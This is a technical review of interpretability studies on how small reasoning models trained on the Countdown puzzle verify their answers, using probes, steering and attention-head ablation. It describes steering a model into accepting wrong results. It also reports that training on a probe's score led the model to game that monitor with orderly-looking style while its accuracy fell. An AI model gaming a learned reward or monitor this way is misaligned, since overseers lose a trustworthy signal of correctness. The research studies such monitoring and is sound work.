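# Verification circuits in small transformers trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks

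## The Countdown task, the training and the parts of the model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train these models mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After this training, the working often includes checks in which the model proposes a result, compares it with what the problem asks for, and writes down whether the two match. Researchers call this self-verification.

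When a model writes "(this works)", the remark does not show how the model made the comparison. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using a network simple enough to analyse. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a single number puzzle and then searched it for the parts that verify its answers. These included attention heads that attend to the target number and feed-forward neurons that promote words such as "success". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and Lee and colleagues claim to have found critical pieces of a verification circuit, not the whole of one. Their motive was partly practical. A growing number of studies suggest that a model's written working does not faithfully reflect its underlying computation, and if that is right,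 watching its internal activity may be a better way to monitor it.

Researchers have looked for checking mechanisms in models ranging from single-layer transformers to networks of 3 billion parameters, and this report calls all of them "small". Some of the studies worth comparing replace reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example text token by token. For example, in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 transformers from scratch on the written traces of search programs working on the same kind of puzzle. A model that has copied thousands of written checks may work differently inside from one that learned to check because checking improved its score, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

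### The puzzle

Countdown is named after a television game show. The solver gets three or four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In Lee and colleagues' example, the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28. The model briefly restates the problem and then tries five combinations.

| Combination | Intermediate step as written | Result as written | True value | Remark |
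|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | 10 − 20 | −10 | 6 | (not 28) |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 26 + 20 | 46 | 46 | (not 28) |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 54 − 20 | 34 | 34 | (not 28) |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 54 + 20 | 74 | 74 | (not 28) |
| 40 × 14 ÷ 20 | 560 ÷ 20 | 28 | 28 | (this works) |

An attempt is a combination that the model writes out and evaluates, and its verdict is the remark in brackets. The model writes each attempt and its verdict on one line, as in "40 + 14 - 20 = 54 - 20 = 34 (not 28)". After the fifth line, the model writes the successful equation and repeats it between answer tags, where the scoring program looks for it.

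The first row contains a mistake. Forty minus fourteen is 26, so the combination comes to 6, but the model has written −10. The verdict is still correct, since neither number is 28. In another trace from the same paper, a similar mistake makes the verdict wrong. The numbers are 3, 87 and 38, the target is 46, and the model begins with 87 − 38 − 3, which is 46. It miscalculates the result as 113, writes "(not 46)", and goes on searching. The verdict therefore depends on whether the *written* result matches the target, even when that result is miscalculated. Throughout Lee and colleagues' work on the puzzle, "verification" means only this comparison of two numbers that are both already in the text.

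The model's search is disorganized. Working notes from the same project, *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* (2025), include a trace in which the model must reach 49 from the numbers 67, 90, 60 and 12. It makes seven failed attempts before finding 67 + 60 + 12 − 90, and two of those attempts repeat an earlier sum with its terms in a different order.

Countdown makes it easier to find where the model compares its result with the target, because the target is in the prompt. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one token position to another. So if the model compares its result with the target at all, at least one attention head must retrieve the target or something derived from it. Lee and colleagues chose the task because they could predict this in advance. But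 by the time the model reaches 28 in the fifth attempt, that number has already appeared in the question, in the restatement, and in each of the four rejections, so a head could retrieve it from any of six places.

A program can also label every attempt as solved or not solved, with no human judgement or borderline cases, so a researcher can generate as many labelled examples as the experiment needs. The verdict always appears at a known point. After the result, the model writes an opening bracket and then either "this" or "not", so Lee and colleagues can record the network's internal state just before the verdict appears in the text.

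Countdown is convenient to study, but most reasoning problems do not state the answer in the question. Lee and colleagues call the Countdown case context-based verification, because the model checks against something in the prompt. In prior-based verification, which they think many tasks need, a model has to check against general knowledge. The limitation is acknowledged in the working notes: "In hindsight, the mechanism we found is perhaps expected."

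### From Stream of Search to TinyZero

Researchers used Countdown to study search before they used it to study checking. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, chose the game because the number of possible paths grows quickly. With N numbers left, a solver can choose any pair and apply any of four operations, giving N(N − 1)/2 × 4 options. Four numbers therefore offer 24 first moves, then 12, then 4, or 1,152 paths in all. The team built 12 search strategies from two standard algorithms and used them to produce 500,000 traces, with every false start left in. They then trained a 250-million-parameter transformer from scratch to reproduce the traces. Only about 57% of the traces reached the target. Even so, the model solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, against 25.73% for a model trained only on solutions without false starts.

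Gandhi and colleagues listed the operations that make up a search, such as expanding a state, backtracking and estimating the distance to the goal, and decided which ones the trace should spell out. They left the distance estimates implicit but wrote out the goal check, which tests whether the current number equals the target. Their model writes checks because its training text contained many of them. It already did so before later rounds of fine-tuning, which rewarded correct solutions and improved its search further.

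In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model could learn to write out checks of its work without examples of such checks in its reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this model, R1-Zero. Its developers started with a base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and skipped the usual supervised training on worked solutions. They added together two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the working between designated tags. The first is an outcome reward, which depends on the answer and not on the steps. During training, the model's responses grew longer and came to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company highlights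 an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version of the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and started the problem again.

R1-Zero is far too large for most laboratories to train or dissect. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced its training method within the same month, on only two tasks, Countdown and multiplication. It reports that a 3-billion-parameter base model develops self-verification and search on its own, for less than 30 dollars of computing. A base model with half a billion parameters, trained in the same way, failed to learn to reason. The Berkeley team reproduced the method and one of its effects on two arithmetic tasks, so The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* overstated the result by relaying it as a claim to have replicated the R1 model. This limited reproduction was well suited to interpretability research,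 and Lee and colleagues built their study on the TinyZero code.

### Training the Countdown model

Lee and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, an open base model with 36 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, 576 in total. They trained it to produce the Countdown model, using an accuracy reward for a correct final equation and a format reward for keeping its working between the designated tags.

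Oumi (2025) publishes a lightly modified copy of TinyZero's scoring function in its training library. The function reads only the last line of the response and extracts the equation between the answer tags. It checks that the equation uses every given number exactly once, then calculates the value and compares it with the target to within a hundred-thousandth. A match scores 1. A readable but wrong equation gets a separate format score, which Oumi's copy sets to zero by default. Lee and colleagues describe a slightly different format reward, which concerns the working rather than the answer. Neither version rewards verdicts directly, but verdicts affect which equation the model submits. A false "(this works)" leads it to submit a wrong equation, and a false "(not 28)" makes it pass over a correct one.

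How does a single score at the end change the way a model writes its working? The optimiser needs to know whether a score was good *for that puzzle*, a quantity that researchers call the advantage. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and measures each reward against the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

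where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and derives the advantage from how far the outcome departs from the prediction. Under either method the optimiser then makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse-than-expected answers less likely, in steps of limited size.

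Lee and colleagues say they apply R1-Zero's setup, but their settings include a learning rate for a critic, so the Countdown model was evidently trained with PPO. The choice of algorithm probably matters little. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) also used the TinyZero code to study Countdown. They chose PPO because it was more stable, and noted informally that the algorithms performed about equally well.

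Each training batch held 256 puzzles, with up to 256 tokens for the prompt and 1,024 for the response. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for the model and 10⁻⁵ for the critic. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 limited how far the model drifted from its starting point. Lee and colleagues do not list the sizes of the rewards, but their settings match those of the 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues wherever both papers report them. That study gave 1.0 for a correct answer, nothing for an incorrect one and a bonus of 0.1 for correct format, and it sampled four responses per puzzle. The Countdown model was probably trained with the same rewards and number of samples. The 1,024-token cap leaves room for a few dozen attempts, far fewer than the 1,152 paths of a four-number puzzle, so a model that wrongly rejects a solution may not reach it again.

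Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's writing less varied. Wordings that went with high scores become more likely, until the model produces much the same kind of text every time. This is usually called mode collapse, and people who want varied output regard it as a defect, but it was useful to Lee and colleagues. Their model converged on a single layout, a series of attempts that each end with "(this works)" or "(not …)", so a short script can extract every attempt, result and verdict from thousands of traces.

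The task does not require this layout. In the 2025 experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, which used the same base model and code, Qwen2.5-3B at first wrote remarks in plain language, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later in training it dropped these remarks and tried one combination after another until it reached the right one. (Llama-3.2-3B, a similarly sized model from another family, gained much less from the same training.) If Lee and colleagues' model had also stopped writing evaluations, they would have had no written verdict to study. Qwen's later behavior also suggests that a network can compare its result with the target without writing the comparison down, in which case a written verdict is only one possible sign of the comparison.

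### Inside a transformer layer

Qwen2.5-3B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and its 36 layers revise that vector one after another. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state $x_i$ at position $i$ twice, first through its attention heads and then through its feed-forward part, a gated linear unit or GLU:

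$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{16} \mathrm{head}_h(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\mathrm{new}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{GLU}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

(The formulas here omit normalisation steps, a scaling constant and the encoding of word order.) Every component adds its output to the same running sum, so a head's output in an early layer is still available to a neuron many layers later. This lets two parts of the network with no direct connection work together.

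An attention head does two separable jobs. It decides which earlier positions to draw on, and it decides what to bring over from them. The first job belongs to two weight matrices, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The softmax function makes the shares positive and makes them add up to one. In the Countdown example, $i$ might be the position of the 28 the model just wrote in its fifth attempt, and $j$ the position of the 28 in the question. If the hidden states at these two positions have a large product through $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the head attends from $i$ to $j$. Interpretability researchers call $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ the head's QK circuit.

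What the head then adds to the hidden state depends on two further matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, which together form the OV circuit:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Where a head attends and what information it copies need separate evidence. A plot of attention shares can show that a head attends to the target number, but not what the head copies from it or whether later parts of the network use that information.

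The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and cannot look elsewhere in the text. It first computes a list of activations $m$ from the hidden state, and then uses them as weights on a fixed set of vectors:

$$m = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\, x), \qquad \mathrm{GLU}(x) = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Each $v_j$ is a row of the output matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. A GLU neuron is one unit of this sum, consisting of an activation $m_j$ that changes with the input and an output vector $v_j$ that stays fixed after training. The Countdown model has roughly 11,000 such neurons in each layer. Because $v_j$ is fixed, researchers can find which words it favours without running the model. In Qwen2.5-3B the function $\sigma$ is SiLU, $\sigma(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$, which is slightly below zero for negative inputs, where simpler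 functions give exactly zero. An idle neuron therefore still adds a small multiple of its vector, and the multiple can be negative.

After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector matches, the more likely the token is to come next. At the opening bracket after a result, the only likely next tokens are "this" and "not".

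### Methods for looking inside

The logit lens applies that last comparison at an earlier layer. The researcher takes the hidden state after, say, layer 20, runs it through the output layer, and sees which words score highest. The method needs no training, but it can miss information that the network stores in a form unrelated to any particular word.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from hidden states. For the Countdown model the property is whether the current attempt is correct, and the probe takes the form

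$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(W x)$$

where $W$ has two rows, one for "not solved" and one for "solved". If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and each row of $W$ is a direction that stands for one of the two answers. Success does not establish that the model itself uses the information. A hidden state contains a great deal that has no effect on the next word.

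To find out what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and the model then continues writing without it. If it now writes "(not 28)" after a result of 28, the component was necessary for the verdict, at least in that setting. Steering adds something instead of taking it away. The researcher picks a direction $w$, often a row of a probe, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model runs:

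$$x^{\ell} \leftarrow x^{\ell} + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\ell$ is the layer. If adding the "solved" direction makes the model accept a wrong result, the direction has some causal influence on the verdict. Both methods can mislead, because removing heads or adding a large vector to the hidden state creates conditions that did not occur in training, and the network may fail for reasons unrelated to checking. The usual safeguard for ablation is a control. Lee and colleagues also switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen heads to see whether the damage was specific to the heads they suspected.

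## Reading and steering the verdict in the hidden states

Lee and colleagues used the logit lens and linear probes to examine the Countdown model's hidden states around the opening bracket, just before the verdict. They then added a probe's direction into the running model to see whether the verdict would change.

### The words favoured in the late layers

Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens at the bracket in 300 samples, at every depth, and averaged the resulting probabilities. These are the leading words at five of the last nine layers:

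| Layer | After a correct result | After a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | SUCCESS (0.34) | 不符合, "does not conform" (0.23) |
| 30 | SUCCESS (0.28) | 不符合, "does not conform" (0.04) |
| 31 | yes (0.64) | not (0.14) |
| 33 | this (0.50) | not (0.21) |
| 36 | this (0.98) | not (0.25) |

After a correct result, the leading word changes across the layers from a general term of approval to "yes" and then to "this". Of these three, only "this" fits the layout that the model learned to write. "SUCCESS" and "bingo", which ranks third at layer 30, do not fit it either. Most likely, the comparison is complete by layer 28 and the remaining layers turn its outcome into the right token. The logit lens cannot show how much earlier the comparison happened.

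Correct results tend to bring up English words and wrong results Chinese ones, though the Chinese for "exactly" and "matches" also appears after correct results at layer 28. Qwen's training text included a great deal of both languages. Lee and colleagues take the split as a hint about how the model arranges these concepts internally, but don't investigate it further. Anyone who monitored layers 28 to 30 for English words for failure would miss most of the rejections.

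The evidence for wrong results is also weaker. The final probability of "not" is 0.25, which is strangely low at a bracket that can continue only with "this" or "not", and the digits 2 and 3 are among the next most likely tokens. Some of these samples may have come from a slightly different point in the line, where the model was about to write a number. Lee and colleagues do not comment on the low probability or the digits.

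### One probe per layer

Lee and colleagues took the hidden states for their probes from one token earlier, when the model has finished the result and is about to write the bracket. They labelled each of 327,680 states with the verdict that followed, 1 for "this" and 0 for "not". They trained a separate probe for every layer and tested it on 512 further examples. Accuracy was mostly above 90% after the first few layers.

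Probing one token before the bracket is a better test than probing at the bracket. At the bracket, the last layers must contain the verdict because the model is about to output it, so a probe would succeed trivially. One token earlier, the next token is a bracket whichever way the comparison comes out, so predicting it does not require the network to separate right results from wrong ones. The hidden states separate them anyway, which means that the comparison, or something correlated with it, takes place before the model has to output the verdict.

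It is hard to say how far the probes' 90% exceeds the accuracy of always answering "not solved", because Lee and colleagues do not give the share of correct attempts in their data. That guess would be right four times out of five in the trace that ends with 28, and seven times out of eight in a trace with seven failures before the solution. The labels also record the verdict the model wrote, not whether the combination actually solves the problem, so the probes predict the model's coming verdict. For example, the correct combination 87 − 38 − 3 counts as "not" because the model miscalculated and rejected it.

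High probe accuracy on fresh examples means that the two kinds of hidden state are linearly separable, or nearly so. It does not show that the model uses this information, since the model might discard it at the end of the result and repeat the comparison at the bracket. The probe's direction may also represent something other than correctness, because a probe will use anything that correlates with the label, such as a resemblance between the digits of the result and those of the target, or the number of attempts so far.

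A probe can even find information that the model really uses and still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose that a hidden state has only two coordinates, and that later layers use the first and not the second. Both are on average one unit higher for a correct attempt. The first is noisy, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normal and independent, the best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its difference in means divided by its variance:

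$$w \propto \left(\tfrac{1}{9},\; 1\right)$$

The better classifier's direction, scaled to length one, is about (0.11, 0.99). Adding this vector to the hidden state moves it almost entirely along the second coordinate, which has no effect. The difference between the two class averages is (0.71, 0.71) after the same scaling. It classifies less well, but adding it moves the first coordinate, which does have an effect, more than six times as far.

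Larger models show the same pattern, though the gap is smaller. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared directions for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define a direction's capacity as how sensitive the model's output is to a small movement along it. Differences in means had 26% more capacity than probe directions, which had 38% more than random ones. For correctness, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction in a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. None of the seven moved the output as intended, though the tests were small.

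### Three steered traces

Lee and colleagues tried to steer the model with their probe's "solved" direction. They scaled the direction to length one, multiplied it by 20 and added it to the hidden state at each layer from 24 to 36, so the thirteen additions accumulate through the network. They print three traces with and without steering.

In the first trace, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. The unsteered model rejects 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 twice in a row. The steered model rejects it once, but the second time it writes "52! Yes, we got it!" and submits the equation. In the second trace, the target is 68, and the steered model writes "exactly!" after getting 66. It also changes 34 to 32, which is not in the puzzle, when it copies the equation into the answer tags.

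The third trace differs in that the model, under steering, accepts a wrong result and then rejects it within a few lines. The numbers are 30, 90, 27 and 19, the target is 74, and the model has again arrived at 52. It writes "52! Indeed" and repeats the calculation, as if to confirm it. It then proposes to try another combination, but writes out the same one, gets 52 again and writes "No luck".

There are at least two possible explanations for the reversal. The steering may have covered only the model's first reaction, after which the model continued as usual. Or the steering may have continued, but the model compared 52 with 74 again when it rewrote the number, and the result was strong enough to override the steering. Lee and colleagues do not state at which tokens they added the vector, so we cannot tell from the trace which explanation is right. They evidently did not steer from the start,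 because each steered trace begins with at least one ordinary rejection.

None of the steered traces contains the phrase "(this works)". An exclamation mark or a word of approval comes right after the number, where the bracket should be. Steering seems to have acted at the end of the result and produced words similar to those the logit lens finds in the late layers, instead of the trained format.

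These examples are qualitative, with no success rate and no comparison with random directions. Lee and colleagues call steering "tangential" to their work and acknowledge that a systematic test might be useful. They state that the opposite direction makes the model reject correct results, but all three printed examples push towards acceptance. The traces show that a large push along the probe's direction can make this model accept a wrong number, in cases the researchers picked.

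### A student project on smaller Qwen models

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for Stanford's CS 224R, provides a more systematic test. It studies Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown and repeats part of the work with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The project spent only about $265 on computing and some of its samples are small, but it includes controls that the three steered traces lack.

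Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of the base model that another developer had already fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions. TinyZero had failed with the base model itself at this size. They trained the fine-tuned model for 100 steps with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a readable but wrong one. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same puzzle. On a test set of 50 puzzles, the share solved at the first try rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

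Probes were trained on hidden states at layer 16 to predict whether the next submitted answer would be correct, then tested on 406 puzzles that the reinforcement learning had not used. The AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct case higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on how many cases are correct. At the tag that closes the working, it rose from 0.904 before reinforcement learning to 0.980 after it. (The project's abstract gives 0.912 and 0.982.) The larger model reached 0.974. The AUROC stayed at 0.562 at random tokens in the working, and fell slightly, from 0.887 to 0.852, at confident phrases such as "this works" or "got it".

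Yeung and Ramaswamy's conclusion that reinforcement learning sharpened the model's internal representation of correctness may be too strong. In one of their checks, a probe trained on the model before reinforcement learning scored 0.953 on the model after it, higher than on the original model. More than half of the improvement in probe score therefore appears without any new direction. The hidden states may have become easier to classify partly because the model now writes different text, with clearer successes and failures.

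The model submitted two or more answers in 84% of responses, which the students trace to a fault in how their evaluation code handled the end of a text. In 490 responses, the first answer was right and the last was wrong. A probe at the start of each answer gave an average score of 0.856 to the first and 0.154 to the last, close to the 0.088 for responses that were wrong throughout. The hidden state thus tracks the equation the model is about to submit, and the students found no sign that it keeps a record of the earlier, correct one.

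When the students sampled 16 responses per puzzle and kept the one the probe scored highest, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model the gain was 8.6 points. When they accepted only responses that scored above a threshold, about half of the puzzles got an answer, and 98% of those answers were correct. Arithmetic can check Countdown answers exactly, so the result matters more for tasks where no exact check exists.

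To steer the model, Yeung and Ramaswamy added the probe's direction at layer 16, at the token that closes the working, and let the model continue to its answer. A strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average hidden state. From 97 starting texts, the model answered correctly 57.7% of the time without steering. At strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, the probe direction gave 56.7%, 59.8% and 51.5%, and random directions gave 63.9%, 57.7% and 54.6%. The differences from random are −7, +2 and −3 points, with no pattern. Each difference has a standard error of about 7 points, assuming the runs are independent. The experiment rules out a large effect on accuracy but could easily have missed a 5-point effect.

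The students then used the probe's score as the reward and recorded the exact checker's score without training on it. In the run that started from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, the two scores moved roughly together for about 30 steps. After that, the probe's score climbed to 0.991 while the checker's fell. By step 99, the checker's score had dropped from 0.572 to 0.321, and accuracy on the first submitted answer had dropped from 55.0% to 23.6%. A second run, from the model without reinforcement learning, went wrong almost at once and ended with 7.3% of first answers correct.

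In the second run, the model learned a style instead. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stock features of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. In the model trained on the exact checker, 15% of responses had at least three of these features, and those responses were more often correct. In the model trained on the probe, every response had at least three, and the connection with correctness had almost disappeared. One of these responses, to a puzzle with a target of 25, offers (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. The probe had evidently used orderly style, a correlate of correctness, as part of its evidence. This did no harm while the two went together, but training on the probe led the model to produce the style even when its answer was wrong.

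Steering the first of these reward-trained models gave a different result from before. At a strength of 1, the probe direction produced 8.3 points more correct answers than a random direction, while a second correctness direction, which the training had not rewarded, scored 1.5 points below random. The students conclude that training on the probe turned its direction into a partial cause of the model's answers. The figures support this only weakly. At a strength of 2, the probe direction scored 5.2 points below random. At a strength of 1, accuracy was 25.3%, against 23.7% with no steering, so most of the 8.3-point gap arose because the random direction lowered accuracy. The probe direction may well have gained some influence, but with around a hundred starting texts, a gap of this size at one of three strengths could also be chance.

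Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried giving the probe a smaller role in training. Multiplying its score by the checker's prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn no more than 0.1. Using the probe only to choose the best four of eight responses for each update also kept training stable, and cut the average number of submitted answers from 1.83 to 0.91. Neither variant improved accuracy significantly when only one response per puzzle was counted. Yeung and Ramaswamy implemented but did not test a third variant, in which the probe supplies only the baseline that RLOO subtracts from the reward.

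### Why the steering results differ

The two Qwen studies only appear to disagree, because they added different vectors at different places and measured different things. A third experiment helps show which of these differences matter. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters from scratch, by supervised learning, on a six-number version of Countdown. In their traces, the solver combines two numbers at a time and can go back to an earlier state. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a trace. The team then steered the model with probe directions, differences in means, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely.

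| | Lee and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy | Nwadike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 3 million |
| Position | not stated, apparently the end of a result | tag that closes the working | many positions in the working |
| Layers | 24 to 36 together | 16 only | many, including single attention heads |
| Strength | 20, on a vector of length one | 0.5 to 2 times the length of a hidden state | several |
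| Measure | wording, in three traces | accuracy, from 97 texts | accuracy, on 256 or 512 puzzles |
| Outcome | accepts wrong results | no gain over random directions | no consistent gain |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. Steering towards "solved" changes what the model writes about an equation but does not help it find a better one. All three steered traces from the Countdown model fail to reach the target, as do their unsteered counterparts. The most striking steering examples in this literature would show no effect if they were scored by answer accuracy.

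In the small model, steering all 22 attention heads with probe directions corrected 3 of 256 answers and spoiled 7. The directly optimised vectors did little better, correcting 5 and spoiling 3 in one of the best cases. However, Nwadike and colleagues found that steering did change the length of the traces and how often the model went back to an earlier state.

Token position comes next in importance. At the end of a result, the verdict is still to come and affects whether the model stops or tries again. At the tag that closes the working, the search is over and the chosen equation is usually already in the text, so attention can copy it. The student project's tests with random directions at this tag support this explanation. Adding a random vector as long as the hidden state turns that state by about 45 degrees, yet accuracy stayed at exactly 57.7%. A vector twice as long lowered it by only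 3 points. The answer therefore seems to depend little on the hidden state at that token and layer, and a better-chosen direction would probably not have mattered much either.

Shafran and Geva offer a way to make the role of position more exact. To a first approximation, the effect of a small push on the probability of a set of words is the product of three factors. These are the direction's capacity, its alignment with the words in question, and the responsiveness of the context. If the words have a total probability of $P$ before the push, responsiveness is

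$$\sqrt{P(1-P)}$$

It is 0.5 when $P$ is one half and about 0.03 when $P$ is one in a thousand. In their experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Words of approval or rejection are plausible next to a new result. But after the closing tag, the model is about to open its answer and write numbers, so a push towards "solved" can promote hardly any suitable words.

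The number of layers steered may matter too. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 while it rated the emotions in short stories. When they added a probe's direction at one layer, the effect disappeared a few layers later because the later layers corrected for it. When they steered a span of seven layers, the effect lasted to the output. Steering with a difference in means worked even at a single layer, as the two-coordinate example would suggest. This evidence suggests that the effect of the students' single push at layer 16 was unlikely to last to the output, while that of thirteen pushes running to the last layer probably would.

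However, steering in the last layers may work simply because the added vector makes words of approval more likely, without changing the comparison between result and target. In the Countdown model, words such as "SUCCESS" and "this" already rank highest in layers 28 to 36. The reversal in the third trace fits this explanation, since the model wrote "Indeed" but then kept searching as though the numbers still did not match.

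The difference in strength is harder to judge, because Lee and colleagues do not give the norm of their hidden states. The students' steering vectors were large, so weakness at the point where they were added is unlikely to explain the null result. The effect of model size is the hardest to assess, because the 3-billion-parameter model is the only one of the three that responded as intended but also the only one whose verdicts anyone tried to change. The students did not repeat their steering at 1.5 billion parameters. A fair comparison would add the direction at the end of a wrong result in a single model, first at one layer and then at thirteen, and would test random vectors of the same norm. It would count changed verdicts separately from changed answers.

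## Attention heads that look back at the target number

The words that appear in the Countdown model's late layers suggest that the model compares its result with the target in earlier layers, and at least one attention head must supply the target for that comparison. Lee and colleagues searched for these heads and then switched them off.

### From a hypothesis to 33 heads

A head whose QK circuit favours similar hidden states will attend from a newly written 62 to a target of 62 in the question, because both positions represent the same number. If the model writes 47 instead, the target is no better a match than many other numbers in the text, so the head attends elsewhere. Such a head compares the numbers through its attention pattern and copies information from the target's position only when they match.

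A head could also attend to the target after every result, right or wrong, and copy its value for later layers to compare with the result. Lee and colleagues hypothesize only that the model checks its work against the target number in the prompt, so their hypothesis covers both designs.

To find candidates, they looked at the attention patterns at points where the model had produced a correct result. They kept every head that met the condition

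$$A_{i,\,t_{\mathrm{ans}}} \ge 0.1$$

where $i$ is the position of the new result and $t_{\mathrm{ans}}$ is the position of the target in the prompt. A head that spread its attention evenly over a text of 200 tokens would give each one 0.5%, so the threshold is about twenty times that level. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 passed. One of them is in layer 31 and all the others are at or before layer 22, well before the layers where the logit lens shows words such as "SUCCESS".

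The rule is applied only to correct results, so it cannot distinguish a head that always attends to the target from one that attends to it only when the result matches. Attention after wrong results would separate the two, but Lee and colleagues do not report it. Rejections also include the target, as in "(not 62)", so the model often has to copy it soon after a result. Some of the 33 heads may pass the rule because they help with this copying, not because they check results.

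The number of heads changed during the project. *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* lists 29 heads, picked by eye from attention plots for one example. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, gives 25, and the May revision gives 33. The 25 is probably a mistake, because an appendix table in both versions names 29 distinct heads while describing them as subsets of the 25. The two lists of 29 are the same length by coincidence, but at least 21 of the heads picked by eye are also in the table, so the informal and formal selections largely agree. Six of the heads in the table are in layer 17, more than in any other layer.

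Lee and colleagues call these heads "previous-token heads", but that term usually refers to heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. Those heads are known mainly for their part in induction, in which a model continues a sequence that it has seen earlier in the text. They record at each position which token came before, and a head in a later layer uses this record to find what followed the current token last time. Lee and colleagues' heads instead attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, however far back, and other researchers would call them duplicate-token heads. The term "target-attending head" avoids the confusion and describes only where the head attends, which is all that the selection rule establishes.

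### Switching the heads off

Attention to the target does not prove that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does on 300 samples in which the model had originally found a correct solution and accepted it. They let the model generate 100 tokens for each sample and set the output matrix $W_O$ of the chosen heads to zero every time the model was about to write a verdict. These heads still compute their attention patterns but add nothing to the hidden state.

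Lee and colleagues counted an intervention as a success if the model reached the solution within the 100 tokens but failed to accept it. Sometimes the model wrote "62 (not 62)" and then immediately gave the equation as its answer, which they counted as a partial success. As a baseline, they switched off 33 randomly chosen heads instead, repeated this five times with new random sets, and averaged the results.

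Turning off the 33 target-attending heads gave a "near perfect" success rate. Turning off just three of them, all in layer 17, had almost the same effect. Lee and colleagues plot the random sets alongside these results but give no exact percentages.

The 33 target-attending heads make up 5.7% of the network's 576 heads, enough to make a baseline of randomly chosen heads important, but the first version of the paper did not have one. A stricter baseline would draw its random heads from the same layers as the target-attending heads, because many of those sit close together while the current random heads are scattered over all 36 layers. If the sampling did not exclude the target-attending heads, a random set would contain about two of them on average (33 × 33 ÷ 576 ≈ 1.9), which would make the baseline slightly too high.

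Lee and colleagues count partial successes towards a perfect score in their appendix, so a near-perfect rate may include puzzles that the model went on to answer correctly. The model could do so because the heads were turned off only when a verdict was due. After it wrote its false rejection, the heads were working again and could have found the match at a later token. Other components might also have detected the match.

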